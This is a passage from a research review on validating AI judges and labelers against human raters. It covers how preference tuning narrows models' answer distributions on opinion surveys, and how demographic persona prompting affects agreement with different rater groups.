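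The largest loss was on toxicity, where the standard check ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first of eight judges and Mistral Small seventh. Mistral Small's filtering decisions were actually the most consistent with human decisions, and Claude's were about 30 percent less consistent. Choosing a judge by one forced-choice measure added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. The standard check doesn't always fail. On one inference task, choosing by Cohen's kappa led to the judge with the most accurate estimate.

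These rankings change because models resolve doubtful cases differently. On fluency, the estimated chance that a judge who picked the negative rating would also accept the positive one ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across models.

The study's main weakness is that the researchers had no human response sets. They constructed them from existing forced-choice votes, trying different values for how often a person who picks the negative rating would also accept the positive one. They took the range of values from the models' behavior and used one value for all items in a task. The 30 percent figure therefore shows how badly the standard check can fail under plausible assumptions, but real raters might behave differently.

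Collecting full response sets may not be necessary. Selecting judges with the new measure worked nearly as well when the researchers assumed that only 100 items had both kinds of human rating. The best forced-choice measure was the KL divergence of the judge's distribution from the human one, which came close to the new measure as long as people rarely had a second acceptable answer. Simple agreement rewards a judge for giving almost no probability to an answer that many people chose, but this divergence becomes very large when that happens.

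### The Alternative Annotator Test

High agreement also leaves open how much is enough to replace people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a test with a yes-or-no result:

1. At least three people label a sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and the model labels them too.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher counts how many of the remaining people chose the model's label and how many chose the absent person's label.
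3. Whichever label has more support earns a point for the model or the person. In a tie, both get a point.
4. A statistical test checks whether the model's share of points is higher than the person's share minus an allowance for the cost of human work. The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

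Suppose three people vote A, A and B. If the model's label is A, it wins when the researcher sets aside the person who chose B, and ties with the other two. If its label is B, it ties with all three. The model can therefore win here only by matching the majority, although matching the minority doesn't make it lose.

When three people vote independently on items that each split 70/30, a model that always picks the majority's answer leads each person by 12 points on average. It would usually pass with 30 items, the minimum for this version of the test. A model that reproduces the split has no lead, so it depends on the cost allowance to pass. With an allowance of 0.1, it would need roughly 100 items for an even chance of passing.

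A judge that never reports dissent can pass the test by Calderon and colleagues, who prove that the best possible judge under it gives the majority label on every item. This judge ties with the left-out rater if that rater also chose the majority label, and otherwise does better because the majority label has more support among the remaining raters. For numerical ratings, the best answer is the average, so if half the raters give a 1 and half give a 5, the ideal judge gives a 3, which nobody chose.

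In one extreme case, experts rated the factual consistency of summaries from 1 to 5, and their majority vote was 5 on 89 percent of the summaries. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always answered 5 would pass. They suggest giving more weight to items with rarer majority labels.

### What passing justifies

Passing is evidence that the model would represent the group about as well as one more person like those in the sample, after allowing for cost. This is a reasonable basis for adding the model to a panel, or using it where a developer would otherwise hire one person per item. Passing doesn't show that copies of the model could replace the whole panel when the developer needs to know how people's answers are divided.

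In the 2025 experiments, for nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed the test with some kind of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, where experts chose the better of two chatbot conversations. This task was the closest of the ten to preference labeling. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority on 68 percent of the items but beat none of the three experts. The sample had only 120 items with about two labels each, so the test may have missed a real advantage.

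Calderon and colleagues recommend other methods for subjective tasks, including ones that assess whether a model can represent a range of opinions. They also suggest adapting the test, for example by giving extra weight to items that a single rater flags as hateful. They expect models to pass less often when raters disagree a lot, because noisy votes make an advantage harder to prove. This gives some protection on divisive items, but the model that picks the majority label would still pass with a large enough sample.

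*AltRA-Test*, the November 2026 successor, doesn't require the same people to label every item. It replaces one human label in each panel with the model's label, and the model passes if agreement within the panel falls by no more than a set margin. Models passed in about half of the real-data experiments. When people split 70/30 on an item, pairs of raters in a three-person panel agree 58 percent of the time on average. Replacing one person with a judge that always picks the majority's answer raises this to 66 percent, so the model scores better by replacing a possible dissenter.

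### Agreement with which people?

An agreement score also depends on who the human raters are. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) used 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated separately. Narayanan kept the summaries and instructions the same but varied the human panel and the size of the judge, using six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

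The largest judge's scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.43 to 0.61, depending on the quality rated, such as coherence or fluency, but with the crowdworkers' average at only 0.03 to 0.07. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55 as model size increased, while agreement with the crowdworkers stayed near zero at every size.

One crowdworker's ratings correlated with the average of the other four at 0.61 to 0.63, so the crowdworkers were not answering at random. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did. A researcher would have called the judge useless if they had only the crowdworkers' labels, and fairly good if they had only the experts' labels.

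The result doesn't show that the judge ignored a valid minority view. The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the news article but hardly at all with which of 16 systems had written the summary, so they were of little use for comparing systems. The experts had seen one another's first scores before giving their final ones, which probably raised their agreement. Narayanan tested only one dataset and one family of models, and didn't identify why the panels differed. Still, both panels were internally consistent yet differed, so consistency alone can't show that a panel's ratings measure what the researcher wants to know.

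### When following the majority removes error

When people disagree because some of them made mistakes, as in checking arithmetic or whether a program runs, a judge that always sides with the majority is better than one that reproduces the disagreement. Suppose a question has one right answer, and each person independently gets it right 70 percent of the time. A judge that always picks the answer most people would give is right every time, while one that reproduces the split is wrong 30 percent of the time. Even the majority vote of 11 people would be wrong about 8 percent of the time.

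Calderon and colleagues tested their method on simulated data in which every item had a true label, and both the people and the model sometimes replaced it with a random one. When the model made far fewer random errors than the people, it could pass the test with no allowance for cost. That is the right result if all disagreement is error, as it was in the simulation.

The agreement score can't show whether this assumption holds, because it is the same whether the 30 percent misread the question or hold a different view. Researchers need other evidence, such as an answer key or, as in VariErr, the raters' own explanations. An answer key also lets them detect mistakes that most people share, which the agreement score can't reveal because a judge that repeats such a mistake matches the majority label.

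Cui and colleagues checked the coding, math and logic questions in their sample this way. GPT-4 called fewer ties than the students and recorded more losses for the model the team had trained. Another expert then worked out the correct answers. By correctness, the team's model won 42 percent of the comparisons, tied 26 percent and lost 32 percent, which closely matched the students' majority votes. On these questions the human majority was the better guide, and GPT-4 had probably underrated the model.

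## OpinionQA and later tests: opinion spread before and after preference tuning

An AI labeler that nearly always gives the most popular answer may have learned to do so in training. Researchers can check this with opinion polls, which record how thousands of people split on the same question. They can put that question to a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and to a tuned version, which developers have trained further to follow instructions or match preferences. They can then compare how closely each version's answers match the public's split.

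### From answer probabilities to an opinion distribution

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave models poll questions with lettered options and recorded the probability that the model would output each letter next. They excluded the option of refusing to answer and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.30, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, the model's opinion distribution is 60, 30, 8 and 2 percent. Constitutional AI produced its soft labels in much the same way.

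Poll options often form a scale, such as "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not too much" and "not at all". If everyone answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to the public than one that answers "not at all", but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 1 for both. Santurkar and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the scale that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. With N options, their score for a question is

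score = 1 − distance / (N − 1),

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for answers at opposite ends of the scale.

The score measures both where answers lie on the scale and how spread out they are. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reprints a question about how high a priority more education spending should be for the US government. About 54 percent of people chose "a top priority", 34 percent "important", 8 percent "a lower priority" and 4 percent "should not be done". A model that puts all its probability on "a top priority" scores 0.79, while one that gives each option 25 percent scores 0.71. A model can therefore score fairly well while showing no disagreement, so measuring spread also requires entropy.

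### OpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues built the OpinionQA dataset from 15 polls in the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. It has 1,498 questions on topics such as guns, privacy and family life, with thousands of respondents per poll. Pew weights the responses to correct for groups that the sample over- or underrepresents, and the researchers could calculate how answers were split within each of 60 demographic groups.

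They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. The table shows how closely six of them matched Republicans and Democrats.

| Model | Further training | Match with Republicans | Match with Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 j1-grande | None reported | 0.797 | 0.792 |
| AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta | Instructions | 0.776 | 0.795 |
| OpenAI davinci | None | 0.769 | 0.781 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-001 | Human-written answers | 0.703 | 0.714 |
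| OpenAI text-davinci-002 | Human-written answers | 0.742 | 0.762 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning | 0.679 | 0.718 |

The study is best known for finding that OpenAI's tuned models leaned toward the views of liberal, educated and wealthy Americans. Their match with Democrats also fell after tuning, so tuning did not only move them toward Democrats' views. The comparison is loose because text-davinci-002 and 003 came from a different base model than the untuned one tested. AI21's model changed much less.

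Loss of spread explains much of the poor match for text-davinci-003, which typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option, such as approval when asked about Joe Biden. The researchers replaced each political group's answers with the group's most popular answer and found that text-davinci-003 resembled these simplified versions of liberals and moderates. It behaved like a labeler that reports the majority label of only part of the public.

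The base models' scores need some caution too, because some of their spread may reflect poor understanding of the question rather than knowledge of what people think. The smallest model, ada, with 350 million parameters, matched both parties better than any other model. On the questions that allowed a refusal, ada gave that option 17 percent of its probability and j1-grande gave it 21 percent, while only 1.5 percent of people chose it. A model that ignored the question and spread its probability evenly over four answers and a refusal would give the refusal 20 percent.

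### Differences between countries

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduces *GlobalOpinionQA*, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey. The paper compares each country's answers with those of one Anthropic model trained with human feedback and Constitutional AI. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of people who speak those languages.

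One question asks whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" 1.35 percent, while 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of people in Turkey and 83 percent of Russians chose it in the surveys. The model's figure is almost 40 points below even the American one. No single distribution could match all three countries, since even 62 percent would be 21 points off for both Americans and Russians.

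Tuned models can also concentrate on a noncommittal option. When asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model gave 67 percent to "depends on the situation" and less than 1 percent to "morally unacceptable". About 31 percent of both Americans and Russians chose "morally unacceptable". A labeler like this would avoid taking a side, but its labels would omit the view of almost a third of the public.

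Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of training on human feedback and found no strong effect on which countries' opinions the model's answers most resembled. They did not report a base model's answers. Their test measured whose opinions the model reflects, so it doesn't show whether more training narrowed the spread.

### Base and tuned versions compared

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, made the missing comparison on 741 of the GlobalOpinionQA questions. As a control, they randomly reassigned each model's probabilities among the answer options, which keeps the spread but removes any information about which answers are popular. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon distance from Americans' answers, where lower is closer, and the average entropy. Americans' answers had an entropy of 0.99.

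| Base model and tuned version | Distance: base | Distance: tuned | Distance: base, shuffled | Entropy: base | Entropy: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Alpaca | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 1.38 | 1.15 |
| LLaMA, Tulu | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 1.38 | 0.67 |
| Llama 2 7B, Chat | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| Llama 2 13B, Chat | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 1.19 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 1.40 | 0.81 |
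| GPT-3 davinci-002, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 1.24 | 0.76 |

Every base model was closer to Americans than its tuned version was. The same held for Japan and Germany. (The OpenAI pair may not be a true match, because the company doesn't say how it made GPT-3.5 Turbo.)

The base models' answers, however, were more spread out than people's, while those of every tuned model except Alpaca were less spread out. In four of the six pairs, even the shuffled base model was closer to Americans than the unshuffled tuned model was. A large part of the base models' advantage therefore comes from spreading probability across the answer options. Shuffling did make every base model a worse match, so their answers also contained some information about which options people prefer.

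### Asking newer models for an answer or a percentage

Later studies suggest that tuned models represent public disagreement more accurately when asked to state percentages than when their own answers are counted. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, tested 15 models on questions from OpinionQA, the World Values Survey and a survey about science and health. They either asked a model each question five times and counted its answers, or asked it to state the percentage for each answer. On the same kind of score that Santurkar and colleagues used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 72.5 out of 100 on OpinionQA with counted answers and 91.7 with stated percentages.

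The gap partly reflects the method, because five answers can only give shares in steps of 20 percentage points, and the researchers used a setting that makes unusual answers rarer. OLMo 2 7B, a small open model, did better with counted answers, and the scores come from only a tenth of the study's 92 questions. Still, a low score for counted answers doesn't prove that a model has lost information about how people split.

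Kambhatla and colleagues also used human data to fit a formula that corrects each share the model reports. On OpinionQA, this raised the average score for counted answers from 72.5 to 89.1. But when the model reports the same split on two questions, the formula corrects both in the same way, even if people are divided on one and agree on the other. Much of the gain may come from correcting the model's average overconfidence.

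*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compares base and tuned versions of models on 59 Pew questions about the economy. For the counted answers, each model replied 100 times in its own words without seeing the options, and an AI judge matched each reply to an option. The table shows the percentage of a model's answers that would have to change for its split to match the US public's.

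| Model | Base, counted answers | Tuned, counted answers | Base, stated percentages | Tuned, stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 23.7 | 44.7 | 19.4 | 19.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 23.6 | 29.0 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 25.3 | 42.9 | 20.6 | 17.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not available | not tested | not available | 13.0 |

When the researchers counted the models' answers, the tuned models were much further from public opinion than the base models, even though the researchers prompted them to reflect the full range of American opinion and used a setting that increases variety. The tuned models' replies were also 8 to 14 times as similar to one another in wording as the base models' replies. When they stated percentages instead, the tuned models matched public opinion as well as their base versions or better.

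Giving every option 25 percent would have scored 25.1, so the base models' counted answers were hardly better than an even split on this measure. They did clearly better on the Wasserstein distance, so their wrong answers tended to be near the right ones on the scale. The two versions also needed different prompts, which may account for some of the gap. The base models continued an interview, while the tuned models followed an instruction to simulate a participant. The leading companies don't release the base versions of their strongest models, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison on them.

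*SimBench* found that base models predicted human answers better on questions where people disagreed more, while instruction-tuned models did better on questions where people agreed. This would be expected if tuning concentrates probability on fewer answers, since concentrated predictions fit questions where most people answer the same way. *Spectrum Tuning*, a 2025 paper on training models to match distributions, also found that instruction tuning makes models match the split in human answers less closely.

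### Why tuning could narrow the answers

Pretraining encourages a model to reproduce a mix of opinions. If 70 percent of the writers who address a question give answer A and 30 percent give B, the model predicts their text best by assigning those probabilities. Sorensen and colleagues argue that the later stages of training do not encourage this.

Supervised fine-tuning, usually the first of those stages, trains the model to imitate example answers. If each prompt has only one example, the training data don't show that other people would have answered differently. The training objective need not cause narrowing, though. Jo used the same type of objective to train a small tuned model, Llama 3.2 1B, on the full distributions of human answers in OpinionQA. Its average distance from people fell from 0.22 to 0.13 on questions it had not seen. Spreading out the original model's probabilities by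 the same factor on every question reduced the distance to 0.17, so roughly half of the improvement did not require learning anything about individual questions.

Majority labels are another possible cause, as are labels from a single AI labeler, because both can leave dissent out of the training data.

Reinforcement learning can narrow answers even when the reward model is perfect. At the theoretical optimum, it multiplies the starting odds of A over B by e^(d/τ), where d is the reward gap between A and B and τ is the drift penalty. Suppose the starting model gives A 70 percent of the time, and the reward model has learned the correct gap for a public split 70/30. The assistant then gives A 84 percent of the time with τ at 1, 93 percent with τ at 0.5, and 99.99 percent with τ at 0.1, because the split counts twice, once in the starting model and again in the reward. Real training stops well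 short of the optimum, and survey questions are rarely among the training prompts, so this explains the direction of the effect better than its size.

Grief-Albert and colleagues also suggest that tuning teaches a model to speak as one character, a helpful assistant, and that the model may then answer a survey as that assistant playing a member of the public. They don't test this against the simpler explanation that tuning lowers entropy in general.

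### What the experiments have separated

Comparing matched base and tuned models shows that later training changed their answers, but not which part of the training did so. Some evidence points to supervised fine-tuning. Text-davinci-001, which Santurkar and colleagues say had no reinforcement learning, still matched the public less well than davinci. Alpaca and Tulu, which had only instruction tuning, had lower entropy than LLaMA, though Tulu's fell much further.

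In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) used TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that often attract false answers, to test models from successive stages of training. Liu sampled ten answers per question and clustered them by similar wording. Ten clusters means that all ten answers were worded differently.

| Model family | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
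| Zephyr (built on Mistral 7B) | 9.28 | 8.63 | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3 (built on Llama 3.1 8B) | 9.46 | 9.02 | 9.31 |

Both families used direct preference optimization, which trains the assistant on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Liu identifies this method as the main cause of narrowing in Zephyr, because the share of questions whose ten answers all fell into one cluster rose from 1.5 to 4 percent at that stage. Measured by the average number of clusters, though, supervised fine-tuning contributed just as much to the narrowing. The effect depends on the training recipe, since in Tulu 3 variety rose again in the last stage, which also included reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

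Zephyr's preference data came from UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had labeled. Liu had no version of Zephyr trained on human labels for comparison, so we can't tell whether the AI labels caused the narrowing. None of these studies compares the opinions of a model trained on individual votes with those of a model trained on majority labels, so the effect of majority labels is also untested here, as is the effect of reinforcement learning on its own.

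Liu's largest drop was in Qwen3-14B, where the average number of clusters fell from 9.26 in the base model to 3.58 in the tuned one. All ten answers fell into one cluster on 28.5 percent of the 200 questions, up from 1 percent. But these were factual questions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The seeds pass harmlessly through the body, and no range of opinion is lost when a model gives that answer ten times.

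The size of the drop also depends on the length limit for answers, which was 40 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) in the main test. In a test with 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens increased the tuned model's average from 3.02 clusters to 8.30, probably in part because longer answers have more room to differ in wording. But a method that compared meaning instead of wording found more repetition, putting all ten answers in one cluster for 79 percent of the full set of 790 questions, compared with 40 percent for the wording method.

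### Several views in one answer

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue that less variety between answers does not necessarily mean fewer views. They sampled five answers from Llama 2 7B and its Chat version to each of 434 controversial questions in ConflictingQA, one of the sources for the No-Consensus Benchmark. GPT-4 sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model's answers mostly took one side, while the Chat model's mostly presented both sides and varied less from sample to sample.

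Asked the same question five times, a base model might reflect a divided public by answering yes three times and no twice, while a tuned model might give the case for each side every time. The tuned model's answers vary less, but a reader learns more about the disagreement from one of them than from one of the base model's.

Lake and colleagues also checked what the Chat model left out. GPT-4 rated how fully the Chat model's answers covered the information in the base model's answers, and how helpful the base answers were. Base answers with information that the Chat model had left out tended to be unhelpful, and one was a block of computer data. This test is limited because GPT-4 is itself a tuned model. If it rated a minority opinion too low, losing that opinion would look like an improvement in quality. Grief-Albert and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which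 tuned models underrepresented the range of human views on open questions, so an answer that covers two sides may still leave out others.

The narrowing can also occur without further training. When Lake and colleagues showed the base model three examples of how an assistant answers, its answers became longer, more helpful and more consistent with one another. Tuning may therefore partly change the model's estimate of what kind of answer the situation calls for.

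An answer that covers both sides is of little use in a preference pair, where the labeler has to choose A or B. It also doesn't show whether the public splits 50/50 or 90/10. Radharapu and colleagues found that a model that answers neutrally may still prefer one of two answers when it compares them.

### From survey answers to labels

These results give developers a reason not to treat a tuned model's repeated answers as a sample of the public. If a labeler's base version gives A a probability of 0.7 on a pair and its tuned version gives 0.99, training on the tuned version's soft labels produces a fitted reward gap of 4.6, compared with 0.85 for the base version's. The survey results make such a change plausible but don't show that it happens.

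These findings about opinions have not been tested on judgments about items. A survey might collect a model's opinion of Joe Biden, while a labeler judges which of two summaries is better or whether a reply is unsafe. Developers often train models to handle political questions in a particular way, and that training may not affect how the models compare summaries. But preference training is based on comparing answers, so its effect on labels could instead be larger than its effect on opinions. SimBench comes closest to a test because it includes material from DICES, but the comparison described above pools questions of many kinds. Anthropic used a pretrained labeler for one version of Constitutional AI and a preference-tuned one for another, but it added written reasoning at the same time, so comparing the two versions would not isolate the effect of tuning.

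Researchers could give a model the same ChaosNLI items or DICES conversations before and after preference tuning, with identical instructions, and compare its probabilities with the human splits. They would need to include items on which people agree, because base models' answers were often more spread out than people's on the surveys, and a base model could otherwise score well just by spreading its probability across the answers.

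## AI labelers given demographic personas

Developers can try to supply the missing variety with persona prompting. They ask one model the same question many times, each time telling it to answer as a different person, such as a 62-year-old Black woman with a college degree, and treat the answers as votes from a pool of raters. The pool can be as large and varied as they like, and it costs very little. It is useful only if the answers differ where real people's answers would. Researchers can check this on datasets that record who gave each label.

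### Jurors learned from real labels

An earlier method imitated particular raters instead of types of people. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained on a dataset of toxic comments to predict how each rater would label a new comment. The user chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six men and six women, split evenly between White, Hispanic, Asian American and Black members. The system draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts each one's label, repeats this with new draws and combines the results into a verdict. Unlike a label distribution, which gives only the number of dissenters, the system also shows which jurors dissented.

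Predictions for individual raters were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicts the same answer for everyone. Eighteen moderators of online communities designed their own juries. These had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset would have supplied by default, and changed the outcome for 14 percent of comments. The method needs many labels from real people, and its juries can include only people like those in the dataset.

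### Silicon samples

Persona prompting seemed to remove that need. In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 thousands of short life descriptions taken from real participants in large American surveys, calling the simulated participants "silicon samples". The links between demographics, attitudes and reported behavior were much the same in the simulated answers as in the real ones. They suggested using such samples to explore hypotheses about US politics before paying for a human survey.

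That is a more modest use than replacing raters. The descriptions could also include a person's party and ideology, which predict political attitudes much better than age or gender predicts whether someone finds an email polite. The choice of model may matter too. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, including Argyle, 2025) compared tuned and untuned versions of six open models as survey simulators. A 2026 study made the same comparison for labeling.

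### Whom personas help

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, including 11 matched pairs of base and tuned versions. The models rated how intimate tweets were, how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite work emails were, all on five-point scales. The human data consisted of 43,402 ratings by 971 people, about six ratings per text. The study compared each model's probabilities for the five answers with the answers of a demographic group, using the same 0-to-1 score that Santurkar and colleagues used for opinion polls.

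Without a persona, the models matched White and college-educated raters best. The average gap between the scores for White and Black raters was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for tuned ones. On a five-point scale, a gap of 0.047 equals moving 19 percent of the answers by one step. There was almost no gap between men and women.

Adding a persona improved the match for 10 of the 11 base models, by 0.014 on average. Among the 12 tuned models, it helped five, hurt five and left two unchanged. The average change for tuned models was close to zero, but personas moved them slightly closer to White raters and to men, and further from women and from Asian and Black raters. The largest losses were on offensiveness, where the score fell by 0.074 for Black raters and by 0.087 for Black women.

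Tuned models were still the better labelers. Without a persona, they were 0.077 ahead of base models, far more than base models gained from personas. Larger tuned models also matched people better, but size was unrelated to how much a persona helped.

### Adding more attributes

*Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested whether fuller persona descriptions improve agreement with individual raters, measured by weighted kappa. The study tried every combination of the available attributes on five tasks, with five models of 3 to 12 billion parameters.

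On toxicity, personas helped four of the five models. Mistral 7B did best when told a rater's political affiliation and whether the rater was LGBTQ, which raised its kappa from 0.276 to 0.323. On politeness, four models did best with no persona, and adding race lowered Llama's kappa from 0.349 to 0.252. Agreement usually peaked at one to three attributes, though a few models did best with four or five, and none did best with the full description.

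Part of that pattern comes from how the researchers compared the prompts. With eight attributes there are 56 ways to choose three but only one way to use all eight, so the best of the 56 would probably score better than the full description even if the number of attributes didn't matter. Comparing the full description with no persona is fairer, because each is a single prompt. On toxicity, the full description was significantly worse than no persona for most models.

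Demographic attributes that strongly predicted people's ratings were no more likely than other attributes to improve a model's agreement with those ratings when included in the prompt. A developer therefore can't choose attributes just by looking at which groups disagree, and needs human labels to test each prompt.

### Larger models and a correction from human labels

These models were small or medium-sized. Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, included some of the leading models of early 2026. They tried to estimate each demographic group's average rating of a collection of texts. The table shows the average error for offensiveness, in percentage points.

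| Model | No persona | Persona | A few labeled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.0 | 8.2 | 13.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.4 | 14.3 | 5.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.1 | 13.1 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.7 | 18.4 | 13.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.9 | 48.4 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.7 | 41.4 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.9 | 64.3 | 21.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 67.3 | 68.7 | 34.1 |

Personas increased the error for six of the eight models, sometimes by a lot. On politeness, they reduced it for four models and increased it for four; Claude Sonnet 4.6's error fell from 12.0 to 6.6 points. On offensiveness, a few randomly chosen examples of human ratings usually helped far more than a persona. This suggests that much of the error came from a general tendency to rate too high or too low, which has little to do with any particular group.

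Mehrotra and colleagues then corrected the models' estimates with 200 human ratings out of 1,000. The correction adjusts the estimate for a whole collection by the model's error on a human-labeled sample, as Nakamura and colleagues' method for counting ambiguous texts does, but separately for each group.

When GPT-5.2 was given personas, its offensiveness estimates for three age groups were off by 19.7 points on average, and by 28.4 points for people aged 50 and over. Correcting the estimates with randomly chosen human ratings reduced these errors to 3.9 and 5.6 points. Collecting more ratings from groups where the model seemed least accurate reduced the error for the oldest group slightly further, to 5.2 points, but raised the average error to 6.0. Collecting extra ratings this way offers no advantage when a model is equally wrong about every group, as happened with datasets of irony and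 hate speech.

Most of the improvement probably comes from the human ratings. Random sampling gave about 22 ratings from the oldest group. If roughly a third of that group's ratings are "offensive", as in the data overall, an estimate from those 22 alone would typically be off by about 7 percentage points. Adding the model's ratings reduced that error only slightly.

### How much demographics can explain

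One explanation for these failures, which the offensiveness data support, is that people of the same age, race or gender still disagree. Black raters' scores were 0.052 above the average on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.2 points on the five-point scale. Ratings of a single comment typically had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. Even if every racial group differed from the average by 0.2 points, race would account for only about 5 percent of the variance.

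Averages over many comments can hide larger differences on a few. For example, raters under 30 gave the highest offensiveness score to the comment "Women's studies is dumb though, stop defending your degree?", while most raters aged 50 and over gave it the lowest. Knowing a rater's age would help a model a lot in predicting these scores, but a persona based on age would miss the one rater in their early fifties who also gave the highest score.

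People also have individual habits. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied the four VariErr annotators. A classifier identified the right annotator 57 percent of the time from a single label and explanation, and 96 percent of the time from the average of 50.

This explains why personas predict individuals poorly, but not why they make a model's answers match a group's overall split less closely. A model could correctly estimate that 70 percent of a group prefers answer A without any information about individuals. The split disappears if each persona gives its group's most likely answer. When 70 percent of every group prefers A, a thousand such personas all answer A, just as a single AI labeler would.

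### Stereotypes and general shifts

A persona may also lead a model to answer with a stereotype. To test this, Occhipinti and colleagues measured how far each group's average rating was from the overall average, and compared that with how far the persona shifted the tuned models' ratings. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Persona | Real difference | Change in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
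| Offensiveness | Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness | White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Offensiveness | Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Politeness | Black | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Politeness | White | −0.001 | +0.051 |
| Politeness | Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The offensiveness results fit the stereotype explanation well. The models exaggerated a real difference for Black raters by about half and produced a difference for women that hardly exists among human raters. The explanation fits the politeness results less well, because every persona, including the White one, raised the ratings. The models had rated emails as much less polite than people did (0.38 versus 0.58), so almost any upward shift would have improved the match.

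Much of the harm to offensiveness ratings also arose because tuned models tended to rate comments as too offensive before they received a persona. Raising their ratings by exactly 0.052 for a Black persona would therefore still have moved them further from Black raters'. If a developer corrected this general error first, personas might do less damage, though the exaggerated differences would remain.

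### Correct averages with too little spread

A simulated group's ratings can have the right average but vary too little. Suppose ten younger and ten older people rate a comment from 1 to 5, where 5 is most offensive.

| | Ten younger raters | Ten older raters | Variance | Share rating it 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Five 5s, five 3s (average 4) | Five 3s, five 1s (average 2) | 2 | 25% |
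| Personas | Ten 4s (average 4) | Ten 2s (average 2) | 1 | 50% |

The personas reproduce both group averages but only half the variance. Age explains half of the variance among the people and all of it among the personas, so the personas make the two age groups look opposed, even though five people in each group gave the same rating. A website that removes comments when at least 40 percent of raters give a 4 or 5 would keep this comment if it used human raters but remove it if it used personas.

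Real data show a similar loss. In one case from Occhipinti and colleagues, four men and four women rated a comment about abortion laws. Both groups gave the same average rating, but the men chose the middle of the scale, while two of the women found the comment not offensive at all and one found it very offensive. Given a female persona, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model put 84 percent of its probability on "not offensive at all". Eight people can't show how men and women differ in general, but comparing only their averages would have missed the women's disagreement.

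Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, used Llama 2 13B to imitate six people who had labeled 1,120 tweets about Brexit for hate speech. Three were Muslim immigrants to the UK, and the other three were researchers with a Western background. Agreement among the six people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.35. Among the six personas, it was 0.58 even at the most random setting, and 0.81 at the least random. The persona of a male Muslim migrant matched two of the Western researchers best. In the published sample prompt, the researchers asked the model about "hate towards Brexit", which isn't the same as hate speech, so the wording may explain some of the mismatch.

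On a second dataset, about abuse of chatbots, agreement among the personas ranged from 0.60 to 0.91, compared with 0.65 among people. High randomness can therefore lower the personas' overall agreement to the human level. The personas still didn't correspond to the people. Seven of the eight human annotators most resembled the same persona, a White British woman, and six of the eight personas were not the closest match for any annotator.

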